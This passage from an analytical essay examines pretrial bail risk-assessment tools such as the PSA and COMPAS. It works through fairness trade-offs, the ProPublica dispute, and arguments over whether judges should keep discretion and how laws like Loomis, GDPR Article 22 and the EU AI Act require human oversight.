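| Weight of a needless restriction (*L*) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of releasing Martin | 0.40 | 0.40 |
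| Expected cost of restricting him (0.6 × *L*) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Restricts above *L* / (1 + *L*) | 50% | 33% |
| Decision | Release | Restrict |

Neither judge has made a forecasting error. New data could still end their disagreement by changing the forecast, since both would release Martin at a 20% risk and restrict him at 60%. They disagree only when the risk is between 33% and 50%. A more accurate tool would move forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, so fewer defendants would fall in that range. But pretrial tools are not accurate enough to keep every defendant out of it.

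Estimates of the right weights differ widely. Chouldechova cites work on Pennsylvania tools that weights a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times a false positive. In the formula, those ratios give thresholds of about 28% and 6%, so Martin would be well above both. In Dane County, the evidence clearly favoured the commissioner over the PSA only when *L* was at least 1.78, so anyone who accepts the Pennsylvania ratios would find that trial inconclusive.

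A recommendation involves this kind of choice even if nobody has written down a value for *L*. Albright calls it a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions. By setting the cutoff at 2 points instead of 14, Kentucky's legislature could have used the same forecasts to recommend fewer releases without cash bail than judges were already granting.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) expresses the trade-off differently, by treating the harm of detaining one person as equal to the benefit of preventing *c* violent crimes. The best rule then detains anyone whose risk of violent crime is above *c*. The paper assumes that *c* is the same for everyone. This keeps the mathematics simple, but a judge might reasonably think it worse to detain a single parent than someone with no dependants.

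### What a tool predicts and what it counts

Judges A and B at least agree about what they want to prevent. With real tools, the outcome being predicted is also in question, because most are presented as predicting crime but actually predict arrest. Mayson explains that nobody has a full record of who committed past crimes. In 2017, American police cleared only 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by making an arrest. Most tools also count an arrest for any offence, so their forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be a poor guide to the serious crime that people fear.

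Predicting arrests also affects racial groups differently. In 2017, Black Americans' arrest rate was at least twice that of white Americans in every category except drink-driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. Mayson gives two possible explanations for such gaps. Police may arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, as they have done with marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at about the same rate. Or the groups may commit some offences at different rates.

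The two explanations call for different remedies. Mayson argues that if arrest records distort the pattern of crime and nobody can correct them, courts should not base forecasts on them. If the records accurately reflect serious crime, changing the tool will not remove the disparity.

Better data on crime would help decide between these explanations, but people could still disagree about whether a past arrest should count against someone. Martin gets three of his seven new-arrest points for his pending charge. Suppose police made that earlier arrest only because they patrol his neighbourhood heavily, and a man across town who did the same thing was never caught. Counting the charge may make the forecast of another arrest more accurate, partly because the same officers are still on Martin's street. But Martin can object that he has a higher score than the other man for the same conduct.

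Bernard Harcourt called criminal history a proxy for race, and Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp disagreed. According to Mayson, they were using "proxy" in different senses. Both claims can be true of the same data. Harcourt meant that criminal history correlates with race, so relying on it affects Black defendants more. Skeem and Lowenkamp meant a variable with no predictive value of its own, and criminal history does have some.

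### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about biased risk scores concerns COMPAS, the tool used in Broward County. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years.

Mayson reports that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

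Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica's own analysis supported this. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) report that predictions of reoffending were correct for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants. Both sides had the numbers right, but ProPublica compared how COMPAS had rated people who later behaved the same way, while Northpointe compared what people with the same rating later did.

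*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in assembling its data, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the argument about fairness remained.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. A group's base rate (*p*) is the share of its members who have a new arrest. Precision (*PPV*) is the share of people flagged as high risk who have a new arrest. The detection rate (*TPR*) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flagged, and the false positive rate (*FPR*) is the share of people without one whom the tool flagged.

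In a group of *N* people, *p* × *N* have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags *TPR* × *p* × *N* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people without a new arrest gives

*FPR* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) / *PPV*] × *TPR*.

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 30% and 20%, with a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 60% in both.

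| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest | 300 | 200 |
| No new arrest | 700 | 800 |
| Correct flags (60% of those with a new arrest) | 180 | 120 |
| Wrong flags (as many as correct ones) | 180 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 180 / 700 = 26% | 120 / 800 = 15% |

The formula gives the same results: (0.3 / 0.7) × 1 × 0.6 is about 0.26, and (0.2 / 0.8) × 1 × 0.6 is 0.15. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet someone who would have stayed out of trouble is much more likely to be flagged in group A.

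In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the precision and detection rates above, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica reported.

A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but the tool would then lose equal precision, miss more people who go on to have a new arrest, or both. To bring group A's rate down to 15%, the tool could wrongly flag only 105 people. If it still caught 180 of those with a new arrest, its precision would rise to 63%, and a flag would mean a higher risk in group A than in group B. If precision stayed at 50%, the tool would catch only 105 and miss 195 instead of 120. Raising group A's cutoff would probably increase precision somewhat and also miss more people. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that matching the white false positive rate at equal precision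 would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest.

She thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for instance by using a separate cutoff for each group. In the threshold formula, this means a different *L* for each race, so two people with the same risk could get different decisions because of their race. Supporters of a single cutoff and supporters of equal error rates can both say they treat people equally.

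Equalising the share of each group that the tool flags can also do harm. Mayson describes a study in which Richard Berk did this with forecasts of violent crime by juveniles. The adjusted tool missed 92% of the white juveniles and 98% of the Black juveniles whom police later arrested for violence. Mayson argues that the extra errors would harm Black victims more, because most violent crime happens within racial groups.

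The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, but bail courts can expect neither condition to hold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for the average scores that calibrated tools give to each group.

Unequal false positive rates are also weak evidence of discrimination on their own. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a group can have a higher rate because it faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or because its base rate is higher. Chouldechova found that among Broward defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. Those factors therefore explain only part of the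 gap. However, COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race, which is evidence against the tool simply overstating Black defendants' risk.

### Forecasts from an unequal past

Mayson thinks the underlying problem is prediction itself. Anyone making a forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past, so if past data show more arrests in one group, an accurate forecast will predict more arrests in that group. Developers can move the disparity from one measure to another but cannot remove it from all of them.

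The same applies to judges, who also learn from the past but from fewer and vaguer examples. Mayson compares an algorithm to a clear mirror and a judge's intuition to a cloudy one. She argues that rejecting the algorithm would only make the inequality harder to see.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects unaided judges to be free of the problem. But it doesn't show that a particular tool is at least as fair as a particular judge, so courts have to test that. The mid-Atlantic city's algorithm would have passed such a test against most of its judges. In Dane County, however, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's excess of needless cash bail was especially large for non-white defendants.

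Mayson would have courts respond to risk with support instead of restraint where possible. If a high score for missing court got Martin reminders and a lift to the courthouse instead of jail, an unequal pattern of scores would do much less harm. The scores might even direct help to the people who need it most.

### Jailing people for a forecast

The threshold formula counts restriction as a mistake only when the defendant would have behaved well. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that a threshold depends on how we value all four possible outcomes, including the correct decisions. It also suggests that detaining someone who would have offended may violate that person's rights.

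To include this view, let *K* be the cost of restricting someone who would have committed misconduct. Restriction then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × *K*, and it is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L* − *K*).

With *L* = 1 and *K* = 0, the threshold is 50%, as it was for Judge A. It rises to 67% with *K* = 0.5 and to 100% with *K* = 1. At 100%, no forecast could justify restriction, so a better prediction would not help a judge with *K* = 1 decide whom to jail.

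Peng and Simard-Halm (2020), in *The Perils of Objectivity*, similarly object that using the past to predict crime threatens the presumption of innocence. They also argue that developers cannot optimise a tool for fairness because there is no agreed, correct answer to train it on. They recall a 1982 RAND study of a scale for identifying high-rate offenders. The scale wrongly labelled more than half of the people it picked out. The idea of imprisoning people based on such scales lost favour because the harm from these errors seemed too great. A more accurate scale might have satisfied critics who objected to the errors, but not those who objected to punishing people for future crimes.

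The objection to jailing legally innocent people because of a prediction applies to judges as well as tools, since a judge who jails someone on a hunch is also predicting. It is therefore a better objection to pretrial detention than to the choice between a judge's prediction and a computed one.

### Scores that compare both decisions

In June 2026, Imai and colleagues proposed a triage score that covers what would happen under each decision the judge could make. Users then attach a value to each result. The table gives invented chances for Martin and another defendant, Paul, who have the same risk of arrest if released. The quoted names are the researchers'.

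| | Martin | Paul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrested only if released ("preventable") | 30% | 5% |
| Arrested either way ("hopeless") | 10% | 35% |
| Arrested only with cash bail ("backlash") | 5% | 10% |
| Not arrested either way ("safe") | 55% | 50% |
| **Risk if released** | **40%** | **40%** |
| **Risk with cash bail** | **15%** | **45%** |

Suppose an arrest counts as a loss of 1 and setting cash bail as a loss of 0.2. Releasing either man has an expected loss of 0.40. Cash bail has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 for Martin and 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 for Paul. The better choice is cash bail for Martin and release for Paul. Using only an ordinary risk score amounts to assuming that arrests after cash bail involve no loss, so both men would get cash bail.

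The answer also depends on the values. If we count the harm of setting cash bail as 0.3 instead of 0.2, the total harm of bail for Martin rises to 0.45, so he should be released too, even though his forecast has not changed.

Imai and colleagues also allow for regret, an extra loss when the other decision would have led to no arrest. Neither a "safe" nor a "preventable" defendant is arrested after cash bail, but bail made no difference for the "safe" one, who would not have been arrested without it. If cash bail carries no other loss and arrests after it are ignored, this regret plays the same role as *L*, and the rule becomes the original threshold formula.

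Nobody can observe which of the four groups a defendant belongs to, because the judge makes only one decision. Imai and colleagues therefore assume that the costs and regrets can be added together. They can then work from the arrest rates under each decision, provided they have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the defendant's behaviour. That condition is more plausible in Utah than in most places because the researchers had the same written files as the judges.

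The researchers then compared Utah judges' decisions with and without the PSA under many sets of values. Adding a little regret widened the range of values under which decisions made with the PSA were better, because judges without it were harsher. This effect weakened at higher levels of regret, because the penalty for releasing people whom cash bail would have stopped also grew. Giving more weight to arrests after cash bail also generally widened the range in which the PSA was better, but for violent arrests it narrowed that range when there was no regret. Under some values, the data did not clearly show which decisions were better.

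The values also affected how much cash bail the best rule recommended. When the outcome was missed court dates and the values included a little regret, a rule that counted dates missed after cash bail recommended much less cash bail than a rule that ignored them.

Imai and colleagues have not built a triage score for any court. Building one would require policymakers to state their values, which they can leave unstated with an ordinary recommendation. It would also require good estimates of how cash bail affects behaviour, which are harder to get than a forecast of what happens on release.

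### Complaints that mix facts and values

Complaints about real tools often combine statistical and normative bias. In *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80% of public defenders believed that risk tools worsened racial disparities. Researchers can test part of that belief by comparing decisions with and without a tool. But the result may depend on whether they compare detention rates, false positive rates or the treatment of people with equal risk, and the defenders may not all have meant the same comparison.

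HRDAG also warns that few jurisdictions validate their tools locally and that the tools risk punishing poverty and instability. A local study would answer the first complaint, but the second could be a statistical problem or a moral one. Suppose a tool adds points for unstable housing. If homeless defendants in the county come to court as often as everyone else, the points are a statistical error, and the court can remove them without debating justice. If homeless defendants miss court more often, the points may be accurate, but the court must still decide whether homelessness should count as a reason to hold someone in jail.

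## The argument for leaving the decision with the judge

Someone has to decide whether homelessness should count against a defendant. A legislature can decide once for all cases, the builders of a tool can decide by choosing which factors it counts, or a judge can decide in each case. The argument for leaving the decision with the judge has four steps.

1. A tool can correct a judge's error only where some record shows that it was an error. Court records can show, for example, that a judge overrates the risk of people from out of state.
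2. No such record shows that a decision was unjust. If a judge jails a single parent with a 30% risk of missing court, nothing that happens later can reveal whether the price was too high.
3. Any recommendation therefore contains somebody's answer to a moral question.
4. So a person who is accountable for the decision should be able to give a different answer and defend it to the defendant.

The first three steps follow from the difference between statistical and normative bias, and they hold up well. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues against giving people such a right, but he accepts that someone might fairly complain if a machine decided a matter of normative reasoning, because the method would not suit the question.

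The last step doesn't follow from the other three. Legislators are accountable too, and they have at least as good a claim to answer moral questions for the public. The argument needs another reason to prefer a judge's answer in one case to the answer legislators gave in advance for all cases.

### Versions of the argument

Peng and Simard-Halm start from the premise that there is no agreed standard of fairness that a tool could be built to meet. They would improve judges' "discretionary bias", their term for the weight a judge gives to a person's particular circumstances, rather than try to remove it. They cite research by Joanna Shapland, who counted 876 different mitigating factors in defence speeches in the United Kingdom. No tool has a field for each of them. Peng and Simard-Halm also admit that some of the biases behind judges' discretion are bigoted.

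Most of their argument concerns punishment, where a judge has to weigh blame. A bail judge is not supposed to punish anyone, so many of the 876 factors should not matter. The moral questions that remain at bail are how much jail would harm this defendant and how much it would matter if the defendant missed court or committed an offence. In the threshold formula, both affect *L*, the weight of a needless restriction compared with a missed offence.

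Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI to change courts most in the areas where people highly value discretionary moral judgment, which they call "equitable justice". These areas include criminal justice. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people who would bring in algorithms because judges are so flawed ignore the emotional and moral side of deciding about people. Judges' failings, however many, do not show that a machine can do that part of the work.

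In *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness*, Morin-Martel (2023) bases the argument on trust. He uses the philosopher Karen Jones's definition of a trustworthy person as someone who is competent and who treats others' reliance on them as a reason to act. A defendant relies on the judge to consider both how likely they are to miss court and what jail would do to them. A risk score covers only the first, so a judge who simply followed it would let the defendant down. But Morin-Martel also thinks a judge who consults an accurate tool is more trustworthy than one who refuses, because people are bad at combining statistics with a vivid impression of a person, and a competent judge should know this and get help.

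In *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*, Simmons (2018) focuses on whether people will accept the result. He cites Stephen Henderson's proposal that a human should always make the final decision, even if this makes some decisions less accurate, because "it seems important to our humanity". Many people share that intuition, but it is a weak justification for jailing someone by mistake.

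### Setting the values in advance

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein reply that a society can choose its values openly before any case arises and then check whether the tool follows them. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe algorithms as having "equity knobs", settings that policymakers can adjust to suit their view of fairness. In New York, the city government chose the Release Assessment's cutoffs using estimates of how many more people judges could release without increasing missed court dates. Anyone can object to those cutoffs, and the city can change them for everyone at once.

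A judge's cutoff is much harder to find. At a 40% risk, a judge whose *L* is 0.6 would restrict Martin, the hypothetical laptop thief, and a judge whose *L* is 0.7 would let him go. Neither judge has to tell him the number, and they probably don't know it themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan add that discrimination by people is hard to fix even after researchers find it. They point to hiring, where audits of how employers treat applicants have exposed discrimination for about two decades without much change.

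Huq's evidence on discretion comes from the federal sentencing guidelines. Judges had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. By one estimate, a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could serve six months longer. Huq doubts that the differences grew just because judges were fitting sentences more closely to each offender.

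Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest, however, that binding guidelines may have moved discretion from judges to prosecutors, who decide what to charge and which plea bargains to offer. The same could happen at bail. Under New Jersey's framework, certain charges lead to a recommendation against release, so prosecutors have some control over the recommendation when they choose the charge.

Simmons describes a paradox in having a judge make the final decision. People want a judge there partly so that someone can show mercy, but mercy to one defendant is in a sense unfair to the next one, who seemed less deserving. The judge's sense of who deserves mercy may also depend on race, class or a persuasive relative, which would bring back the biases that the tool was meant to remove.

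### Cases that nobody foresaw

Rules made in advance are written without knowing the circumstances of each person they will apply to. Suppose Martin missed court last year because he was in hospital, and the court issued a warrant before learning why. The PSA counts the missed date anyway, but a judge can ask Martin why he missed it. A public defender quoted by HRDAG complains that tools "don't ask why someone might miss court".

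Suppose instead that Martin looks after his disabled mother, who has nobody else. This doesn't change his risk, but it makes jailing him much worse. His mother is therefore a reason to change *L*, whereas the hospital stay was a reason to correct the forecast, *p*. Defenders of discretion often use examples like the hospital stay, but only examples like the mother support the moral argument. Better records could correct the forecast without a judge.

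Huq discusses a factual error described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was denied federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious employee looked into it. Huq objects that no court or agency can offer human review only to people like her. People with bad cases, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will also ask for review, and some will win. Whether someone asks may depend more on wealth and education than on the merits of the case. At bail, a request that wrongly succeeds could free someone who then commits a serious violent crime. If a tool keeps missing some relevant fact, Huq would fix the tool for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time.

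This is persuasive for hospital stays, which are common enough to record, but less so for rare circumstances. It does not help with the disabled mother, because no amount of data shows how much her care should count. Huq also replies that even a vague legal standard turns into predictable rules after thousands of cases, and that a tool can then apply them. That may well happen, but someone still has to decide the early cases from which the rules develop.

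He also argues that mercy cannot support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. That argument is stronger for sentencing than for bail. A defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent, and in places like New Jersey the law requires judges to use the least restrictive conditions that will work, so Martin isn't asking for mercy when he asks the judge to consider his mother.

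### Being heard and getting reasons

Research on procedural justice, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, suggests that people care about how a court treats them as well as about who wins. They want to tell their side of the story and to understand the decision. Simmons reports that people value speaking to the decision-maker even when it makes no difference to the outcome. Morin-Martel argues that this is why a tool must remain advisory. A hearing would have little point if the score had already settled the matter.

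Huq is not convinced that a human judge treats people with more dignity than a machine does. In a crowded court, a judge who is a stranger to the defendant may assess them in minutes, in public, and may take a dislike to them. Some people might prefer a machine because it cannot dislike them.

Bail practice weakens the argument about being heard more than Huq's objection does. The Utah judges in the randomised trial made the first decision from a file, and Kentucky's judges made it over the telephone with a pretrial officer. Defendants in both places had no chance to speak to the judge at that stage. Even at hearings, lawyers do most of the talking. The value of being heard is therefore a good reason to hold a proper hearing, but little reason to let a judge override a score without one.

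Simmons tested how the public sees algorithmic advice in an online survey of 600 people. They read about a man arrested for armed robbery and a judge who set bail at either $4,000 or $20,000. Half read that an experienced judge decided alone, and the other half read that the judge accepted the assessment of a computer program with "a high degree of accuracy".

| Bail set | Called the process fair, judge alone | Called the process fair, judge with program |
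| --- | --- | --- |
| $4,000 | 84% | 80% |
| $20,000 | 81% | 83% |

Across both amounts, the program made a difference of about one percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly six. Simmons concludes that the public will accept such tools as long as a human makes the final decision. The survey supports the claim that people will accept the tools, at least when they believe the program is accurate. It could not test whether their acceptance depends on a human making the final decision, because a human did so in every version. The participants were also onlookers, and a defendant facing jail might see things differently.

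Simmons also describes a larger study by A. J. Wang, in which 3,369 people thought it less fair for a judge to consult an algorithm than to consult guidelines or a psychologist. But 66% preferred the algorithm once they heard that it was more accurate, so people may prefer human judgment partly because they believe it works better. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that this preference may fade with time.

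A judge can also give reasons, though American law often requires very few. Simmons describes a 2005 federal appeals court ruling that sentencing judges must respond to a defendant's main arguments. Two years later, in *Rita v. United States*, the Supreme Court accepted a brief statement that did not respond to the defendant's main arguments. Huq adds that officials make many decisions without giving reasons. He thinks the people who design a tool do give reasons, but earlier, when they choose what it should predict and count. Those reasons would explain the general rule to Martin, but not why it should apply to him despite his mother. The argument for discretion depends on someone being able to explain that.

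Some defendants object to any decision that rests on statistics about other people. Huq thinks this objection has some force when a court decides what someone did in the past, because penalties based on group statistics would not deter people from breaking the law. But he points out that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and he finds no obvious objection to using such statistics for predictions like those at bail. Anyone making a forecast has to draw on what other people did. A judge who expects a young man to miss court because young men often do is also using group statistics, but less carefully.

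### Values or poor forecasts

The moral argument supports overriding the advice when a judge has a different view of what matters. If most overrides result from judges' bad forecasts instead, the argument supports very few of them.

Huq cites several studies in which overriding a statistical tool made predictions less accurate, including two of probation officers. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges who overrode the tool also did worse than the tool would have. But these studies measure success by later offending or missed court dates, so a value judgment can show up as an error. Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 45% risk and jails someone without dependants who has a 35% risk. The misconduct rate will be higher among the people this judge releases than among those the tool would have released. The judge may have known that and accepted the added risk for the sake of the parent's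 child.

To tell whether an override reflects a moral view or a misjudgment of risk, researchers can look at what influences the decision. A moral view about jail should not change for four shifts because another judge's defendant committed a murder, as release decisions did in the mid-Atlantic city. Nor can it explain why judges are more lenient toward defendants with puffier faces. Overrides in gun cases are harder to classify. A judge who jails someone for having an extended magazine may be overestimating the risk of an arrest, or may accept the forecast but think a shooting would be so much worse than a theft that even a small risk justifies jail.

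The evidence therefore shows that judges use discretion badly much of the time. It doesn't show that they never use it for its proper purpose, and nobody has measured how often they do. Courts could make this easier to measure by asking judges to record whether they disagree with the forecast or with the recommendation based on it. A judge could disguise a hunch as a principle, but anyone reviewing the records of many cases could see if the judge applied that principle only to some kinds of defendants.

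### What the law requires

The best-known American ruling on the subject is *State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing case from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret and partly because the scores described groups rather than him.

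The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use the scores. In a passage Huq quotes, the court said a score "may not be considered as the determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Huq takes the ruling to prevent courts from fully automating bail decisions, although the case concerned sentencing.

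The court thus accepted the moral argument's conclusion that a person must decide, but the court's rule is hard to enforce. The trial judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Judges may sincerely believe this and still be wrong, and nobody can rerun the hearing to check. Judges can also find enough other reasons to cite in almost any criminal record.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a more general right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Huq notes that the regulation does not apply to criminal investigations, so it is mainly a model for other laws. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the right has failed both to make decisions accurate and to protect people's dignity. He wants the law to support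 human agency in other ways instead of relying only on a human in the loop.

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The preamble adds that a human must make the final decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the oversight duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. A simple points table like the PSA might not meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

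### When oversight excuses a bad tool

Rules like these assume that the person in charge can catch the tool's mistakes. Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), arguing that people mostly can't oversee algorithms as such policies require. The policies can then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a human has the final say, and the tool's builders can blame that human. Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it, before the public decides whether to allow it.

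Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* finds a similar weakness in Article 22, which comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on a case could satisfy a rule like that.

Simmons describes a San Francisco case in which responsibility for a release was unclear. In 2017, police arrested a man for gun possession and a parole violation. Pretrial staff apparently entered the wrong information into the PSA, which then gave him a low score. The court released him, and within days he and another person were accused of a murder. Critics said the judge had given the score too much weight. The staff had made the mistake and the judge had the power to catch it, so each could blame the other. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that leaving the decision with the judge is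 not enough to make anyone clearly accountable for it.

Green's objection is strongest against a court that assumes its judges are a safeguard without checking, and weaker against one that tests how well judges decide with the tool, as Dane County did. The PSA did not significantly change the commissioner's error rate there, so the county had little reason to keep using it, but also no sign that it was doing much damage.

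Many civil-rights groups want neither risk scores nor unguided judges. In 2018, more than 100 organisations signed a joint statement, coordinated by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, that opposed risk tools in pretrial decisions. They also didn't want judges to go back to setting cash bail by instinct, and called for an end to cash bail and the release of most people awaiting trial. Anyone the state still wanted to detain would get an individual hearing with a lawyer, and any tool a court kept should never recommend detention. HRDAG similarly objects that a label like "high risk" reflects how much risk a jurisdiction will tolerate, not a scientific fact.

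This position accepts that recommendations contain moral choices but does not conclude that judges should make all of them. The groups want the law to settle the biggest choice by releasing most people, and to leave the remaining cases to a judge. New York's 2020 bail law did something similar for lesser charges, and both cash bail and detention fell there. The position is weaker for serious cases, because somebody still has to predict what those defendants will do, and a hearing does not make the judge better at predicting.

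### Comparing the designs

Courts have several ways to combine rules, advice and discretion.

| Design | Example | What the judge may do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding rule | New York's ban on cash bail for most lesser charges | Apply the rule | Cannot adapt to an unusual case |
| Limited grounds for departing | Federal sentencing guidelines before 2005 | Depart for circumstances that the guidelines had not adequately considered | Judges and lawyers can stretch the grounds |
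| Reasons for departing | New Jersey's bail statute | Depart on any lawful ground, in writing | Agreeing takes less work |
| Alert after the decision | Morin-Martel's proposal | Decide, then reconsider if the tool strongly disagrees | No court has tested it |
| Scores without a recommendation | Matrix that the PSA's support organisation now favours | Choose the cutoff | The cutoff may stay hidden |

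A binding rule suits questions on which the public has made up its mind and exceptions are rare. If the rule can require detention, a defendant with a disabled mother cannot argue that the circumstances justify release. That is one reason why binding rules are easier to defend when they protect liberty. If a rule wrongly releases someone, the state may be able to ask for stricter terms later, but someone wrongly jailed has already lost days of freedom and perhaps a job.

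A legislature could allow exceptions but exclude hunches by limiting the grounds on which judges may depart from the bail recommendation. A judge could cite a specific fact that the score leaves out, such as the hospital stay, or an unusual harm from jail, such as the effect on Martin's mother. A general feeling that Martin seems unreliable would not qualify. This design fits the moral argument best because it gives the judge the most freedom where records are least informative. It would not be easy to run. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* warns that dividing work between humans and machines creates problems of its own. A determined judge could also probably find a fact that the score leaves out in most files.

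Requiring judges to give written reasons when they depart from a recommendation does not limit their grounds for departing, but it gives an appeal court something to examine. It also makes following the recommendation easier than departing from it, even when the recommendation is wrong.

In Morin-Martel's design, the judge decides first, and the tool issues a warning only if its risk assessment sharply conflicts with the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested such a warning for judges about to release a very high-risk defendant. Morin-Martel adds one for judges about to jail a very low-risk defendant, since otherwise the warnings could only increase the number of people jailed.

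Having judges decide before they see the advice would also give the court a record of how often advice changes decisions, which ordinary override rates cannot provide. Morin-Martel also suggests comparing the results when judges changed their minds with the results when they did not, though that would work only for people whom judges released. The alerts might have little effect, however. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who had already given an answer kept it in about four fifths of the cases where the program disagreed.

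A court can also give the defendant a way to object. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. In a place like Utah, where judges made the first decision without a hearing, a prompt chance to contest it might help Martin more than the judge's power to override. Much would depend on the terms of the right. Morin-Martel points out that in Canada, defendants who want a court to review a bail decision must prove a clear legal error or a material change in their circumstances, and few can do that.

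### Discretion that the advice already steers

A judge can keep full legal power over a decision and still have little practical freedom. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for appeals over unemployment benefits. A tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would sign the decision, but one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. The referee could still decide either way, but five minutes is too short to form an independent view, and the investigation would be a reason not to disagree.

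Bail judges have room to reject the tool's advice. Judges in Kentucky and Utah still went against more than half of the recommendations to release, so whatever is wrong with their decisions, they were not simply following the tool.

Steering is more worrying when judges might not notice it. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who saw a tool's predictions seemed to give risk more weight when deciding whom to detain. If this happens to judges, the power to override the tool offers no protection, because they won't correct a shift in their own priorities that they haven't noticed. The moral argument depends on the judge being an independent source of answers, and a tool that changes what judges care about makes them less independent even when they often reject its advice.

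The risk of blame can also make judges more willing to reject a tool's advice when it favors release than when it favors detention. A judge who releases someone against the advice has a warning on file if things go wrong, while a judge who jails someone against it risks little. New York's judges rarely released people on their own recognizance when the tool advised against it. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city often released people, mostly on cash bail, when the tool recommended detention.

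So the defendants who most need a judge to override the tool, those it wrongly recommends detaining, may benefit least from the judge's power to do so. A court that wants to keep that power meaningful could stop issuing detention recommendations, as the civil-rights groups and the PSA's own support organisation urge. The judge could still jail someone like Martin after a hearing, but would have to justify the decision without pointing to a printed recommendation.
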